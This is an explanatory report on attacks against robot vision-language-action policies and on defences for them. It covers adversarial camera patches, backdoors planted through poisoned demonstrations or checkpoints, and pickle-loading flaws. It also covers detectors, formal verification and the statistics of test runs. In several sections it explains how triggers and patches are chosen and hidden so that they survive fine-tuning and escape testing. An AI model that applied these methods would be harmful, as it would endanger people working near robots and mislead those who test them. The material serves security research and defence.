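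The attack targets only the first of the model's ten denoising steps. Adding the next two steps to the objective weakened the patch, which then eliminated 77.5% of π0's successes instead of 99.8%. Pixel changes that misdirect one step can conflict with those that would misdirect another, so a patch designed for several steps is a compromise. An error in the first step also carries over into all the later ones before the arm moves.

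In five rollouts that Tae and Lee examined closely, the gripper closed within the first seven commands, before it was near anything to grasp. The arm then travelled 41 cm on average but came no closer to the object than about 19 cm.

Pan and colleagues' attack computes a new pattern for each new observation and targets all the denoising steps as well as the final motion. With changes to pixel values of at most 1 level in 255, it cut the π0.5 model's success rate by 38 percentage points on one LIBERO task, compared with 17 for a version that targeted only the final motion. On two other tasks, the full attack cut success by only 2 and 5 points. The study tested one model in simulation and did not measure contact forces or collisions. Pan and colleagues decline to generalise their results to all flow-matching policies or to physical harm.

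It is also unclear how well these attacks transfer between large models. A DRIFT patch made for π0 eliminated at most 9% of π0.5's successes, and one made for π0.5 eliminated 25% of π0's. However, *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) reports strong transfer across policies with a patch designed for that purpose, so it is risky to treat DRIFT's weak transfer as protection. An attacker can also choose which object the robot mishandles by moving this patch, without computing a new one.

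### How realistic are these attacks?

There is little evidence from physical arms. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes tests of a 3D-printed ball with a 3 cm radius and a computed surface pattern on a two-armed robot in five tasks. Success fell by 81.4% for the RDT model and by 82.2% for π0. The paper reports these drops relative to simulation, so some of the loss may come from moving to a physical robot rather than from the ball.

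*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports a black-box patch that made a physical robot fail in every test, including three trials with the patch in different positions. There were too few tests to estimate a success rate. The paper also explains that attacks can be weaker on hardware because the arm's mechanics and the smoothing of its path can reduce the effect of wrong commands. A larger and more varied set of trials on physical arms would be more informative than another simulated attack with a 99% success rate.

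An attacker using a physical patch does not need to observe the robot for a whole task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch computed from only the first 40 images of a run that could last 220 to 520 steps. With this patch fixed in place, OpenVLA failed in 72% to 90% of simulated rollouts, depending on the group of tasks. The attacker still needed information from inside the model. OpenVLA also fails fairly often without an attack, so the patch did not cause all of these failures.

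An attacker only needs to put a patch where the camera can see it. In a warehouse, they could stick it on a parcel without breaking into the robot's computer. Placing the DRIFT patch on the gripper has one advantage for an attacker, because the gripper stays in roughly the same place in the wrist camera's image. But Tae and Lee added their patch to the images digitally, so they did not test whether it would still work when printed, worn or under glare.

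A digital attacker needs a way to alter images between the camera and the policy. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on false data in robot networks and on weaknesses in the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework. If the model runs on a remote computer, as in many of Physical Intelligence's applications, the images also cross a network. Encryption and authentication can protect the images in transit, but not if the attacker controls the robot's own computer.

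An attacker with that much access may not need adversarial images. They could send false motor commands, or replay old images so that the policy doesn't respond to a person who has just walked up. Subtle image changes are more useful if the commands are better protected than the cameras, or if the attacker wants the fault to look like an ordinary mistake by the policy. The physical patch is therefore probably the more worrying threat for most robots, even though researchers have tested it less.

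### What defences gain and cost

The best-documented defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrained OpenVLA's image encoder to give nearly the same output with and without a patch. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, found a pattern of internal activity that rises when a patch is in view. Without changing the model itself, they weakened this activity whenever a simple detector raised an alarm. The table shows success rates on LIBERO.

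| Defence | Model | Attacked, without → with defence | Not attacked, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | OpenVLA | 0% → 34% | 75% → 73% |
| Detect and suppress | π0.5 | 26% → 32% | 54% → 55% |
| Detect and suppress | SmolVLA | 6% → 8% | 41% → 37% |

The OpenVLA figures are averages over all four groups of tasks, and the other figures come from the ten longest tasks, with the patch appearing ten times per rollout. Adversarial training helps the most and has only a small drawback, but the robot still failed in two thirds of attacked rollouts, and in 91% on the longest tasks. The retrained encoder was also more robust to two other patch attacks, although one of them still caused failure in 78% of rollouts on average.

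*Input purification* tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the policy. Tae and Lee used JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Strong compression stopped nearly all DRIFT attacks on three of the four LIBERO groups, but on the longest tasks the patch still eliminated 16% to 21% of successes. Success without an attack ranged from 71% to 100% across the settings they tried. When the attacker designed the patch to account for the compression, the share of successes lost rose from 2% to 28.7%, still far below 99.8%. Compression therefore seems worth having against DRIFT, but Horiba and colleagues note that it gave limited protection against the patches by Wang and colleagues. It may also reduce normal success more on other models, since even light JPEG compression coincided with large losses in the LIBERO-MOR tests described earlier.

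Randomised smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. For image classifiers, it can guarantee that no sufficiently small perturbation changes the result, though Pan and colleagues note that it significantly reduces accuracy. They did not test it on a robot. A patch makes large changes to a few pixels, which may exceed the limit of the guarantee. If the method averages motions, it could also bring back the averaging problem of plain behaviour cloning.

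DRIFT is strong evidence against relying on a second camera for protection, because it defeated π0, which has two cameras, through the wrist camera alone. π0 combines both images in one network, and nothing in its training makes it ignore one image when it conflicts with the other. A patch may not mislead every camera, and Xu and colleagues' attack did raise the failure rate less for the two-camera models OpenVLA-OFT (62 points) and π0 (31 points) than for OpenVLA (75 points), which has one camera. But these models also differ in other ways, as the team acknowledges.

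Horiba and colleagues' results suggest that detecting an attack is easier than repairing its effects. Their detector caught 82% to 85% of patched images and raised false alarms on less than 1% of clean ones. But even when the team correctly labelled every image as patched or clean for the defence, π0.5's success rose only from 26% to 29%. It may therefore be better to stop the robot when the detector flags an image. But at the lower of the detector's two false-alarm rates, 0.39% per image, a run with 100 observations would have about a one-in-three chance of a needless stop, if false alarms are independent. The detector would also have to catch patches unlike those it trained on, which the team has yet to test. And an attacker who only wants to halt the robot could do so with a patch that the detector catches.

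## Can training data or a downloaded model hide an attack?

The attacks on camera images described so far target a policy after it has been trained. An attacker who can change the training data or the model file can instead make the policy misbehave when it encounters something the attacker chose, such as a red mug on the table. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a *backdoor* and the mug its *trigger*.

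### Where outsiders could interfere

Many robot developers start from demonstrations recorded by other laboratories, or from a *checkpoint*, a file of model parameters that someone else has trained. OpenVLA, for example, learned from 970,000 demonstrations, according to *BadVLA* (2025), a study of backdoors in such models. Developers then fine-tune the checkpoint on a much smaller set of demonstrations from their own robot.

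Anyone who contributes to a shared training pool can alter recordings, and so can a contractor who records local data. Five altered recordings make up a tenth of a 50-demonstration dataset, but only about one in 200,000 of the recordings in OpenVLA's pool. Whoever publishes a checkpoint can plant behaviour in its parameters, and an outside provider hired to train a model controls the whole training process. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes backdoors planted in a finished model only by flipping bits.

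The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) distinguishes attackers who control the training process from those who can only poison the data. An attacker who controls training can write a loss function that rewards the hidden behaviour, whereas one who only poisons data has to rely on the model learning it during the victim's ordinary training.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Some poisoning just makes a policy worse. In one of *BadVLA*'s comparison experiments, a crude attack that paired a trigger with random motions cut success to zero whether or not the trigger was present. A developer would notice that in the first few test runs. But a backdoor leaves normal performance almost unchanged, so a success rate measured without the trigger doesn't show how the policy behaves with it.

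In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) used a simulated car race to show that training data can hide an attack. They added a small red patch to 2.3% of the training images, all from moments when the expert driver accelerated. They left every recorded action unchanged, so checking the data for wrong actions would not reveal the attack. The poisoned policy scored 839 points on average, against 841 for a policy trained on clean data. But when the patch appeared, the poisoned policy accelerated 96% of the time, compared with 31% for the clean policy.

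Even a test that happens to include the trigger may not reveal much. Showing the patch at 100 random moments in a run lowered the average score by less than 5%, because accelerating on a straight road does little harm. Showing it only when the policy was nearly certain that it should do something else lowered the score from 833 to about −4,700.

Suppose the trigger for an attack on a robot arm is a particular mug that appears in one in every 500 ordinary runs. A company that makes 200 test runs has a 67% chance of never encountering it. If the mug appears once and the robot fails, the measured success rate drops by half a percentage point, and the engineers will probably record an ordinary failure. An attacker can make discovery even less likely by requiring both a rare object and an unusual word in the instruction.

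### Backdoors in robot arms

*BadVLA* assumes that the attacker controls training. The attacker trains the visual part of OpenVLA to encode images containing a trigger very differently from images without it, so the rest of the network receives inputs it has never learned to handle. When the trigger is present, the arm starts normally, then drifts off course and fails. These tests were all in simulation.

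In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a base model before its release and then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a customer would. Their attack, INFUSE, makes the robot fail when it sees an everyday object such as a blue mug. They tested it in simulation and on a physical Franka arm.

An attacker may prefer the robot to do something specific. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered 4% of the demonstrations so that a Franka arm carried out a different task when a blue cube was on the table and the instruction contained a secret word. In one version, the arm threw a piece of fried chicken into the bin. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked with two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, and altered five demonstrations. When a common workshop object was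 in view, the arms dropped the screw or reel of solder wire they were lifting.

| Study | Where tested | Data altered | Success without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Simulation | Attacker controls training | 93% to 100% | 0% to 5% success |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulation, after clean fine-tuning | Attacker controls base model | 92% to 98% | 0% to 5% success |
| Zhou and colleagues | Physical arm, after clean fine-tuning | Attacker controls base model | 28% | 5% success |
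| Li and colleagues | Physical arm | 4% | 60% | Attacker's task done in 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two physical arms | 10% | 37 of 40 runs | Attack worked in 36 of 40 runs |

The simulated rows for *BadVLA* and Zhou and colleagues show results for OpenVLA on the four groups of LIBERO tasks. The physical results vary more. Zhou and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 79.8% on the Franka arm, but that figure mainly measures the share of normal successes lost, and the clean model completed only 29% of its tasks. The industrial result is the most worrying for a factory, although it comes from ten runs per task and condition. Dropping a screw doesn't exceed any limit on speed, torque or position, so a safety system that checks only those limits would not prevent it.

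None of the policies in the table generates motion by diffusion or flow matching. The best evidence on those methods comes from π0.5, which Zhou and colleagues also attacked in simulation. After fine-tuning on clean data, it succeeded in 91% of rollouts without the trigger and 8% with it. The action generator probably offers little protection, because it uses whatever the visual part of the network passes to it.

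The poisoned datasets were also small, so these experiments do not show how many altered recordings an attacker would need to plant a backdoor in a policy trained on a million demonstrations.

### Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

Studies differ on whether fine-tuning, which changes a model's parameters, overwrites hidden behaviour. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survived further training on other groups of LIBERO tasks, with attack success between 71% and 100% on the new tasks. When Zhou and colleagues planted the same kind of backdoor in a base model and fine-tuned it on clean data, OpenVLA's task success with the trigger present recovered to 62%. They argue that *BadVLA* assumes an attacker who can influence the customer's fine-tuning, which someone who only publishes a checkpoint cannot do.

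The INFUSE backdoor survived fine-tuning because the team planted it in parts of the network that barely change. When they planted it in the parts that change most, fine-tuning erased nearly all of it. A developer who downloads a checkpoint can't rely on fine-tuning to clean it, since the attacker chooses where to hide the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning as a defence on the screw-sorting task. The attack still worked in three or four of five runs, and the robot never completed the task with the trigger in view.

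### Careless demonstrations

Poor data causes far more routine damage than attackers do. It lowered success on the nut-and-rod task described earlier, and it can produce something close to a backdoor. If an operator who pours sloppily always works next to a red toolbox, the policy may learn to pour sloppily whenever the toolbox is in view.

The simplest remedy is to filter recordings one at a time, as Balaji and colleagues did when they discarded demonstrations that damaged an object. But a recording can look fine by itself and still harm the policy, for instance by teaching a strategy that works only in the operator's hands. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, instead traces the robot's successes and failures back to particular demonstrations using *influence functions*. An influence function estimates what would happen if one demonstration counted slightly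 more in training, without repeating the training. In its standard form,

influence of demonstration i = −∇J · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the demonstration's contribution to the training loss, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole loss, and J is the policy's expected performance, whose gradient has to be estimated from rollouts. The term −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ describes how the parameters would shift, and ∇J converts that shift into a change in performance. If the result is negative, the policy would probably perform better without that demonstration. Agia's method, CUPID, applies this to diffusion policies. Its test cases include datasets of mixed quality and datasets in which an irrelevant cue happens to coincide with an action.

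Because the calculation depends on rollouts, it is unlikely to expose a backdoor that has never been triggered. In rollouts without the trigger, a poisoned demonstration may look harmless or even useful. After an incident, investigators could run the same calculation on recordings of the robot misbehaving to help find the responsible data.

### What defences catch

Compressing the camera images, which stopped most of the DRIFT patches described earlier, does little against these attacks because a mug is still recognisable in a heavily compressed picture. At the strongest compression tested, attack success was still 98% for *BadVLA* and 88% for INFUSE. Li and colleagues found that randomised smoothing did not weaken their attack either. A language model that screened instructions for suspicious wording reduced the rate at which the robot did the attacker's task from 75% to 55%. Adding a protective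 sentence to every instruction reduced it to zero, but the robot then also failed all of its normal tasks.

Zhang and colleagues had more success by finding suspicious objects in the background and removing them from the image before the policy received it. The robot completed the sorting task in all five runs with the trigger present, although the attack still had some effect in one. The method removes only background objects, so it would miss a sticker on the screw box or a word in the instruction.

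Another approach is to monitor the policy's internal activity. *TMT* (2026) presents a detector that learns from normal runs what the network's encoded inputs look like and how activity usually changes from one layer to the next. It raises an alarm if either looks unusual. The evaluation used three attacks on a version of OpenVLA: *BadVLA*, GoBA and DropVLA. GoBA uses everyday objects as triggers and redirects the robot to the attacker's goal, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) also describes. DropVLA makes the gripper open. Each detector was trained on three LIBERO tasks and tested on seven others.

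| Attack | Caught by TMT | TMT's false alarms | Highest detection rate among ten other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | 100% | 0.6% | 100%, with 0.6% false alarms |
| GoBA | 83% | 8.6% | 43%, with 43% false alarms |
| DropVLA | 74% | 0% | 26%, with no false alarms |

An attack that makes the robot move erratically is thus easy to detect, but one that produces sensible motion toward the wrong goal is much harder. On a physical arm running π0.5, *TMT* caught every GoBA attack without a false alarm. A simple detector did the same, although it had caught fewer than 1% of GoBA attacks in simulation, which suggests the physical test was easier.

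The detection rates for new tasks also depend on an earlier, confirmed attack on a familiar task. The part of the detector that follows activity between layers needs that attack to determine which layers to watch. On its own, the other part caught only 15% of DropVLA attacks on new tasks. Alarms for DropVLA came, on average, nearly six predictions after the trigger appeared. If the robot executes eight commands per prediction at 20 commands a second, that delay is more than two seconds, and the gripper may already have dropped its object.

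The same study tried to repair the compromised policies by training each one to respond to images with the trigger as it had responded to the same scenes without it. Success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, and success without it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. This is a good way to repair a policy after an attack, but a developer can't use it until someone discovers the trigger, because the training requires images that contain it.

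### When the software is the weak point

An attacker may not need to train anything. Many Python programs save and transmit data in a format called pickle, which can include instructions that the computer executes when it loads the data. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes how a malicious checkpoint could use pickle to take full control of a computer running an Nvidia library for recommendation systems. The same danger also applies to any robot software that loads checkpoints this way. Saving parameters in a format that holds only numbers would prevent this attack, but not a backdoor, because a backdoor is stored in the parameter values themselves.

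LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform from Hugging Face, has a documented flaw in its network connection. The platform has nearly 24,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub (The Hacker News, 2026) and can run a policy on one computer and the robot on another. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), versions up to 0.5.1 loaded pickle data that arrived over the connection between them, which was unencrypted and did not check who had sent the data. Anyone who could reach either computer over the network could run their own code on it. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and lists a fix as planned for version 0.6.0.

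None of these studies or advisories documents a poisoned or backdoored robot policy outside research. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because an attack would be hard to notice. A backdoored policy passes its tests until its trigger appears, and the failure that follows, such as a dropped screw, can look like an ordinary mistake.

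## What can be proved about a policy before it is deployed?

A backdoor can survive testing because tests only sample a policy's behaviour. A proof would cover every input in a stated range, including those no tester tried. But for robot arms controlled from camera images, researchers can so far prove only narrow statements about small parts of a policy.

### What a proof needs

A proof of safety needs a precise statement of what must never happen and a definition of the conditions under which the guarantee should hold. It also needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, and a bound on what the network can output under those conditions.

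The safety limits, starting states and model needed for a proof are easy to specify for a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) required the cart to stay within 35 cm of the centre of its track and the pole within about 46° of upright. They defined a region of starting states and used a simulator as the model. Although the network took only four numbers as input, they did not prove a bound on its output. Instead, they sampled simulated runs until they could state, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of runs would break a limit. This weaker guarantee covered a region six times as large as the one they could certify mathematically for a simple linear controller.

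For an arm working near a person, the property might be that the gripper stays at least 10 cm from the person's hand for 10 seconds. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of the field, describe a notation called signal temporal logic for such requirements:

□[0, 10] ( d ≥ 10 cm )

The square means "at every moment in this interval", and *d* is the distance between gripper and hand. A camera image does not give *d* directly. A small colour image holds about 150,000 numbers, and nobody has a formula that computes the distance to a hand from them, let alone whether anyone gets hurt. A second network could estimate *d*, but the proof would then depend on a network that nobody has verified.

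The allowed conditions are just as hard to write down. Verification tools often let every colour value vary by a tiny amount, which describes sensor noise but not a new tablecloth or a child reaching into the scene. Another approach replaces the camera with a network that generates images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which five numbers determine a picture of a vehicle ahead. A proof can cover every picture the generator produces, but a real camera may produce others.

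A proof can start from real images when the target has a known shape. In *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026), a program calculates where runway markings could appear in the image from each range of camera positions, then discards the positions that contradict the actual image. The remaining positions are certain to include the true one, provided the number of wrong pixels stays within a stated limit. A factory could perhaps use this method with printed markers on its fixtures. A mug of unknown shape behind a cereal box lacks such a reference, as does a human hand, because its shape keeps changing.

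### Passing a range of inputs through a network

A *reachable set* contains everything that can result from a stated range of inputs. The calculation is easiest to follow for a single ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

If *x* can be anything from −1 to 3, ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 3. This interval is exact, but the computed range can become too wide when a later part of the network combines ReLU(*x*) with *x* again. For example, ReLU(*x*) − *x* always lies between 0 and 1. A tool that stores only the two intervals has to allow for ReLU(*x*) being 0 when *x* is 3, and 3 when *x* is −1, although neither can happen. It therefore computes a range from −3 to 4, which is seven times as wide as the true range.

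Better tools keep track of the connection. One method uses *zonotopes*, sets in which several quantities can depend on the same unknowns. For this ReLU, it replaces the exact output with a sloping band:

0.75x + 0.375 ± 0.375

The band contains the true output for every *x* from −1 to 3. Subtracting *x* leaves −0.25x + 0.375 ± 0.375, which ranges from −0.75 to 1. This range is much narrower than the one from the interval method, but still 75% wider than the true range.

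A tool can get the exact answer by treating negative and positive inputs to a ReLU as separate cases. But each ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) cite this growth in *NNV3* as one reason exact analysis can become impractical for large networks, for which their verification tool offers a sampling-based method.

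### How the bounds become useless

The excess width compounds from layer to layer. If each layer made the set 20% wider than necessary, the set would be about 27 times too wide after 18 layers, the depth of a fairly small image encoder. A diffusion policy then runs its denoising network repeatedly. Each round combines the network's output with the chunk it was given, much as ReLU(x) − x uses *x* twice. Ten rounds through a four-layer network add 40 layers, which at the same rate would widen the set by another factor of nearly 1,500.

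Diffusion policies are also harder to verify because they start from random Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. A proof can cover only noise that is fixed in advance or noise within a limited range, and the second option leaves a small probability that the real noise falls outside that range.

All of this concerns a single prediction. To prove something about a whole run, a tool must pass the set of possible actions through a model of the robot's motion, feed the resulting states back into the network, and repeat at every step. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated these methods mostly on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Another method in their survey divides all possible states into a grid. A seven-joint arm has 14 joint angles and speeds, so even a coarse grid with ten values for each would have 100 trillion cells, without including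 any objects.

The two vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition had only about 70,000 parameters each, while π0's vision-language model has 3 billion. Vision transformers belong to the same family of networks as the image encoders in many VLAs. The tools had to show that changing each colour value by at most 1 level in 255 would not alter how these two networks classified a tiny picture. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so size is not the only obstacle. The tools may improve quickly, since a two-person team using Claude took two months to build the one that came second. But a better tool would still need a definition of harm and a set of allowed scenes.

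### Training a policy that is easier to bound

In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to limit how much a policy's commands change when someone slightly moves the fixed camera. Their method avoids passing a set through the image encoder. A frozen encoder turns the images from two cameras into 1,024 numbers, and a fixed layer compresses these to 32. A small flow-matching policy then generates a chunk of ten commands in a single flow step.

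The team measured how far the 32 numbers shifted when the camera turned by up to 1° about each axis and moved by up to 1 mm in each direction. In about 95% of cases, no number shifted by more than 0.24. During training, a program therefore takes a box that extends 0.24 to either side of each number, passes it through the small policy as a zonotope, and measures the width of the resulting set of commands. The loss penalises a set that is too wide:

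L = L(imitation) + λ · max(0, width − target)

The weight λ rises while the average width exceeds the target and falls once it drops below.

This method does not work on an off-the-shelf policy. Huang and colleagues replaced some of the network's smooth functions with ReLUs and changed how it normalises its internal values. When they applied the same training to all 1,024 numbers instead of the compressed 32, the best policy succeeded in only about half its attempts.

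### Conformal calibration

The reported guarantee comes from *conformal calibration* rather than from the zonotopes. This method uses a sample of held-out runs to set a threshold that a new run has at most a chosen probability of exceeding.

Suppose that engineers have 99 calibration runs, each with a score for which higher is worse, and want a threshold that a new run will stay within 95% of the time. They sort the scores and take the 95th smallest. If the new run comes from the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold. For *n* runs and an allowed probability α of exceeding the threshold, the place to choose is

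k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of scores, and the policy can be any kind of network.

Huang and colleagues used 200 starting positions of a simulated task, putting a bowl in a drawer and closing the drawer. For each position, they drew one random camera shift and scored it by the largest change it caused in any commanded movement or rotation. For a 99% guarantee, the formula gives *k* = 199, so the threshold, which they call a radius, is the second-largest of the 200 scores.

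The table gives the median of three training runs for each method, in the simulator's command units. The last two columns show how much the command can change when the 32 numbers vary within the box. One gives the upper limit proved using zonotopes, and the other gives the largest change that a deliberate search found.

| Training | 99% radius | Proven limit | Largest change found |
|---|---|---|---|
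| Imitation only | 0.191 | 650 | 0.62 |
| Matching the outputs for shifted and unshifted images | 0.201 | 653 | 0.64 |
| Adversarial training | 0.138 | 483 | 0.40 |
| Penalising the width of the set | 0.111 | 2.5 | 0.16 |

For the ordinary policy, the proven limit is about a thousand times larger than the largest change the search found. The limit is valid, but it is useless because it would allow almost any motion. Training on the width greatly shrinks the limit, but it is still about 16 times larger than the largest change found. The sampled radius is more useful, and the new training reduced it by about 40%.

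On the drawer task, the three policies trained this way still succeeded in 86% to 88% of fresh rollouts with the camera in place and in 92% to 98% with it shifted. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

The results were weaker across all ten tasks of LIBERO-Long. Only three of the policies trained on the width reached 85% success both with and without a camera shift, though only one of the comparison policies did. On the task of putting soup and sauce in a basket, the radius fell from 0.132 to 0.048, but success without a shift also fell from 60% to 30%. The radius means little without the success rate, because a policy that ignores its camera and always makes the same movement has a radius of zero.

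### What the radius leaves out

The guarantee covers only a camera shift of 1° and 1 mm, with the wrist camera, lighting and objects unchanged. Heat or a loose mount might cause a shift this small, but someone who knocks a camera can easily turn it by 10°, which cut average success to about 60% in tests by Cui and colleagues.

The radius also limits only how much a command can change. If the policy would have struck someone's hand with the camera in its proper place, a radius of 0.111 means it will issue nearly the same command with the camera shifted. The score excludes the opening and closing of the gripper, so a shift that made the robot drop a glass could leave the radius unchanged.

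The test also leaves out compounding error. Huang and colleagues recorded the test states in runs with an unmoved camera, then compared the policy's commands in each state with and without the camera shift, so changes in the commands could not build up over a run.

Engineers could apply the same calibration to a quantity more closely related to harm, such as the highest contact force in a complete run. Under the conditions tested, that force would then stay below the threshold with a stated probability. This method would work even for a large VLA that no verification tool can analyse, but it would require enough runs with force measurements.

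### Bounds on how well training generalises

A *PAC-Bayes bound* addresses a different uncertainty, which is how much worse a network might do on new data than on its training data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The bound applies to networks with random weights. They follow one distribution, P, chosen before the network sees the data, and another, Q, after training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

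R ≤ R̂ + √(2R̂C / N) + 2C / N

where C = KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N / δ)

Here R̂ is the average loss on N training examples, and R is the expected loss on new ones. KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved the distribution of the weights. If that distribution barely moved, the network cannot have memorised much, so its training loss is a better guide to its loss on new data.

The bound is informative only if KL is small compared with N. With a training loss of 0.02, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a KL of 100 limits the expected loss on new data to about 0.06. A KL of 10,000 gives a limit of 2.2, which is uninformative because the loss is already assumed to be at most 1. The bound also requires independent examples, but successive moments of one demonstration depend on each other. If each demonstration is instead treated as one example, and there are 140 of them, even a KL of 100 gives a limit of 1.7.

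In *PAC-DP*, Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned this formula into a training loss for diffusion policies. On one difficult task, tool hanging, average success in simulation rose from 40% to 74% for policies that received the objects' positions instead of images. The training method is promising, but it does not provide a certificate. The team multiplied the KL term by a factor between a ten-thousandth and a millionth, did not cap the loss at 1, and ran the robot with the average weights instead of random ones. They report no value for the bound.

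Even a tight bound would cover only the error in estimating noise, and the robot's success rate can drop even when that error shrinks. On the nut-and-rod task, PAC-DP reduced the error on held-out data from 0.093 to 0.038, but success fell from 92% to 90%. On a two-arm task, the error fell by about two thirds and success fell from 76% to 70%. Mandlekar and colleagues had found a similar mismatch for older policies.

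Yeganegi and colleagues also report 200 successes in 200 runs on a physical arm. The policy generated only 20 trajectories for these runs, five for each of four tasks, and the arm executed each one ten times without feedback or replanning. The runs show that the arm can repeat 20 good motions, but they are not 200 independent tests of the policy, and they do not test how it responds when an object moves.

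### Proving something about a smaller part

Since a complete policy is too large to verify, some researchers aim to prove a simple property of a small outer layer. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a mobile robot's policy in two. A large controller turns the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units uses this list and readings from safety sensors to choose the movement. In one task, the sensor readings are 11 distances from a laser scanner.

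Engineers can write a rule about a measured distance, such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead, and use the sensor's range to define the allowed inputs. The rule must hold for *every* list the large controller could send. Wherever verification succeeds, neither a misleading patch in the camera image nor a backdoor in the controller can make the small network break the rule.

Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. It did not succeed for all inputs, so a separate program called a shield checks the remaining cases while the robot runs and replaces unsafe movements. The table shows the results in simulation. "Certified" is the share of the small network's possible inputs for which verification succeeded.

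| Task | Certified | Success, without → with shield | Violations, without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Indoor driving, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Indoor driving, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% |
| Outdoor walking robot | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% |

The certificate is statistical because the verification method samples inputs. Its settings allow up to 0.5% of the certified region to be wrong, with 99.99% confidence. In 18 runs on a physical wheeled robot, the robot never collided when the shield was on and collided in 28% of runs when it was off. It succeeded in 61% of runs either way.

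This is also the more workable aim for robot arms, but these experiments covered only navigation, with three or four possible movements. An arm has to touch things, so a rule against approaching any nearby object would prevent it from picking up a cup. Its sensors would have to distinguish the cup from a hand, which brings back part of the perception problem. A verified stopping motion avoids some of this, because the proof then concerns whether the arm can halt in time rather than which actions the policy will output. Distance readings also cannot capture every hazard. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass placed too near the edge of a table, which their method does not cover.

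## How many test runs are needed to trust a policy?

Nobody can yet prove that a complete policy is safe, so most of the evidence has to come from test runs. According to *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs on physical robots, most published evaluations use 25 rollouts or fewer per condition and give no confidence intervals. A reliable ranking would take about ten times as many rollouts.

### What a perfect score is worth

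Suppose a robot completes 20 rollouts out of 20. A policy with a true success rate of *p* does this with probability p²⁰, so one that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of a perfect score. The usual 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its lower limit is therefore the success rate at which a perfect score would have a 2.5% chance:

p²⁰ = 0.025, so p = 83.2%

A robot that succeeds twenty times in a row could still fail about one attempt in six in the long run. Ten rollouts leave even more uncertainty. *HAF-VLA* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, gives a success-rate interval of 0% to 28% for a policy that failed all ten attempts, and 11% to 60% for one that succeeded three times.

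Comparing two policies takes more runs because chance affects both results. The table shows how many runs each policy needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

| True success rates | Runs per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,320 |

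Halving the gap between two policies' success rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to tell them apart. On physical robots, this soon takes a lot of time. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) spent over 20 hours comparing seven models in more than 800 rollouts of 90 seconds each, and could try each policy only once per task variant. At that pace, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one on a single task would take nearly 18 hours.

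For safety, the more useful number is often an upper limit on how frequently something bad happens. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of *n* runs without a single event is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% limit of

q ≈ 3 / n

A hundred clean runs therefore support a rate below 3%. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 clean runs, or 31 days of back-to-back 90-second rollouts. If the event happens once during the test, the company needs about 47,000 runs.

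### Bounds on a policy's worst case

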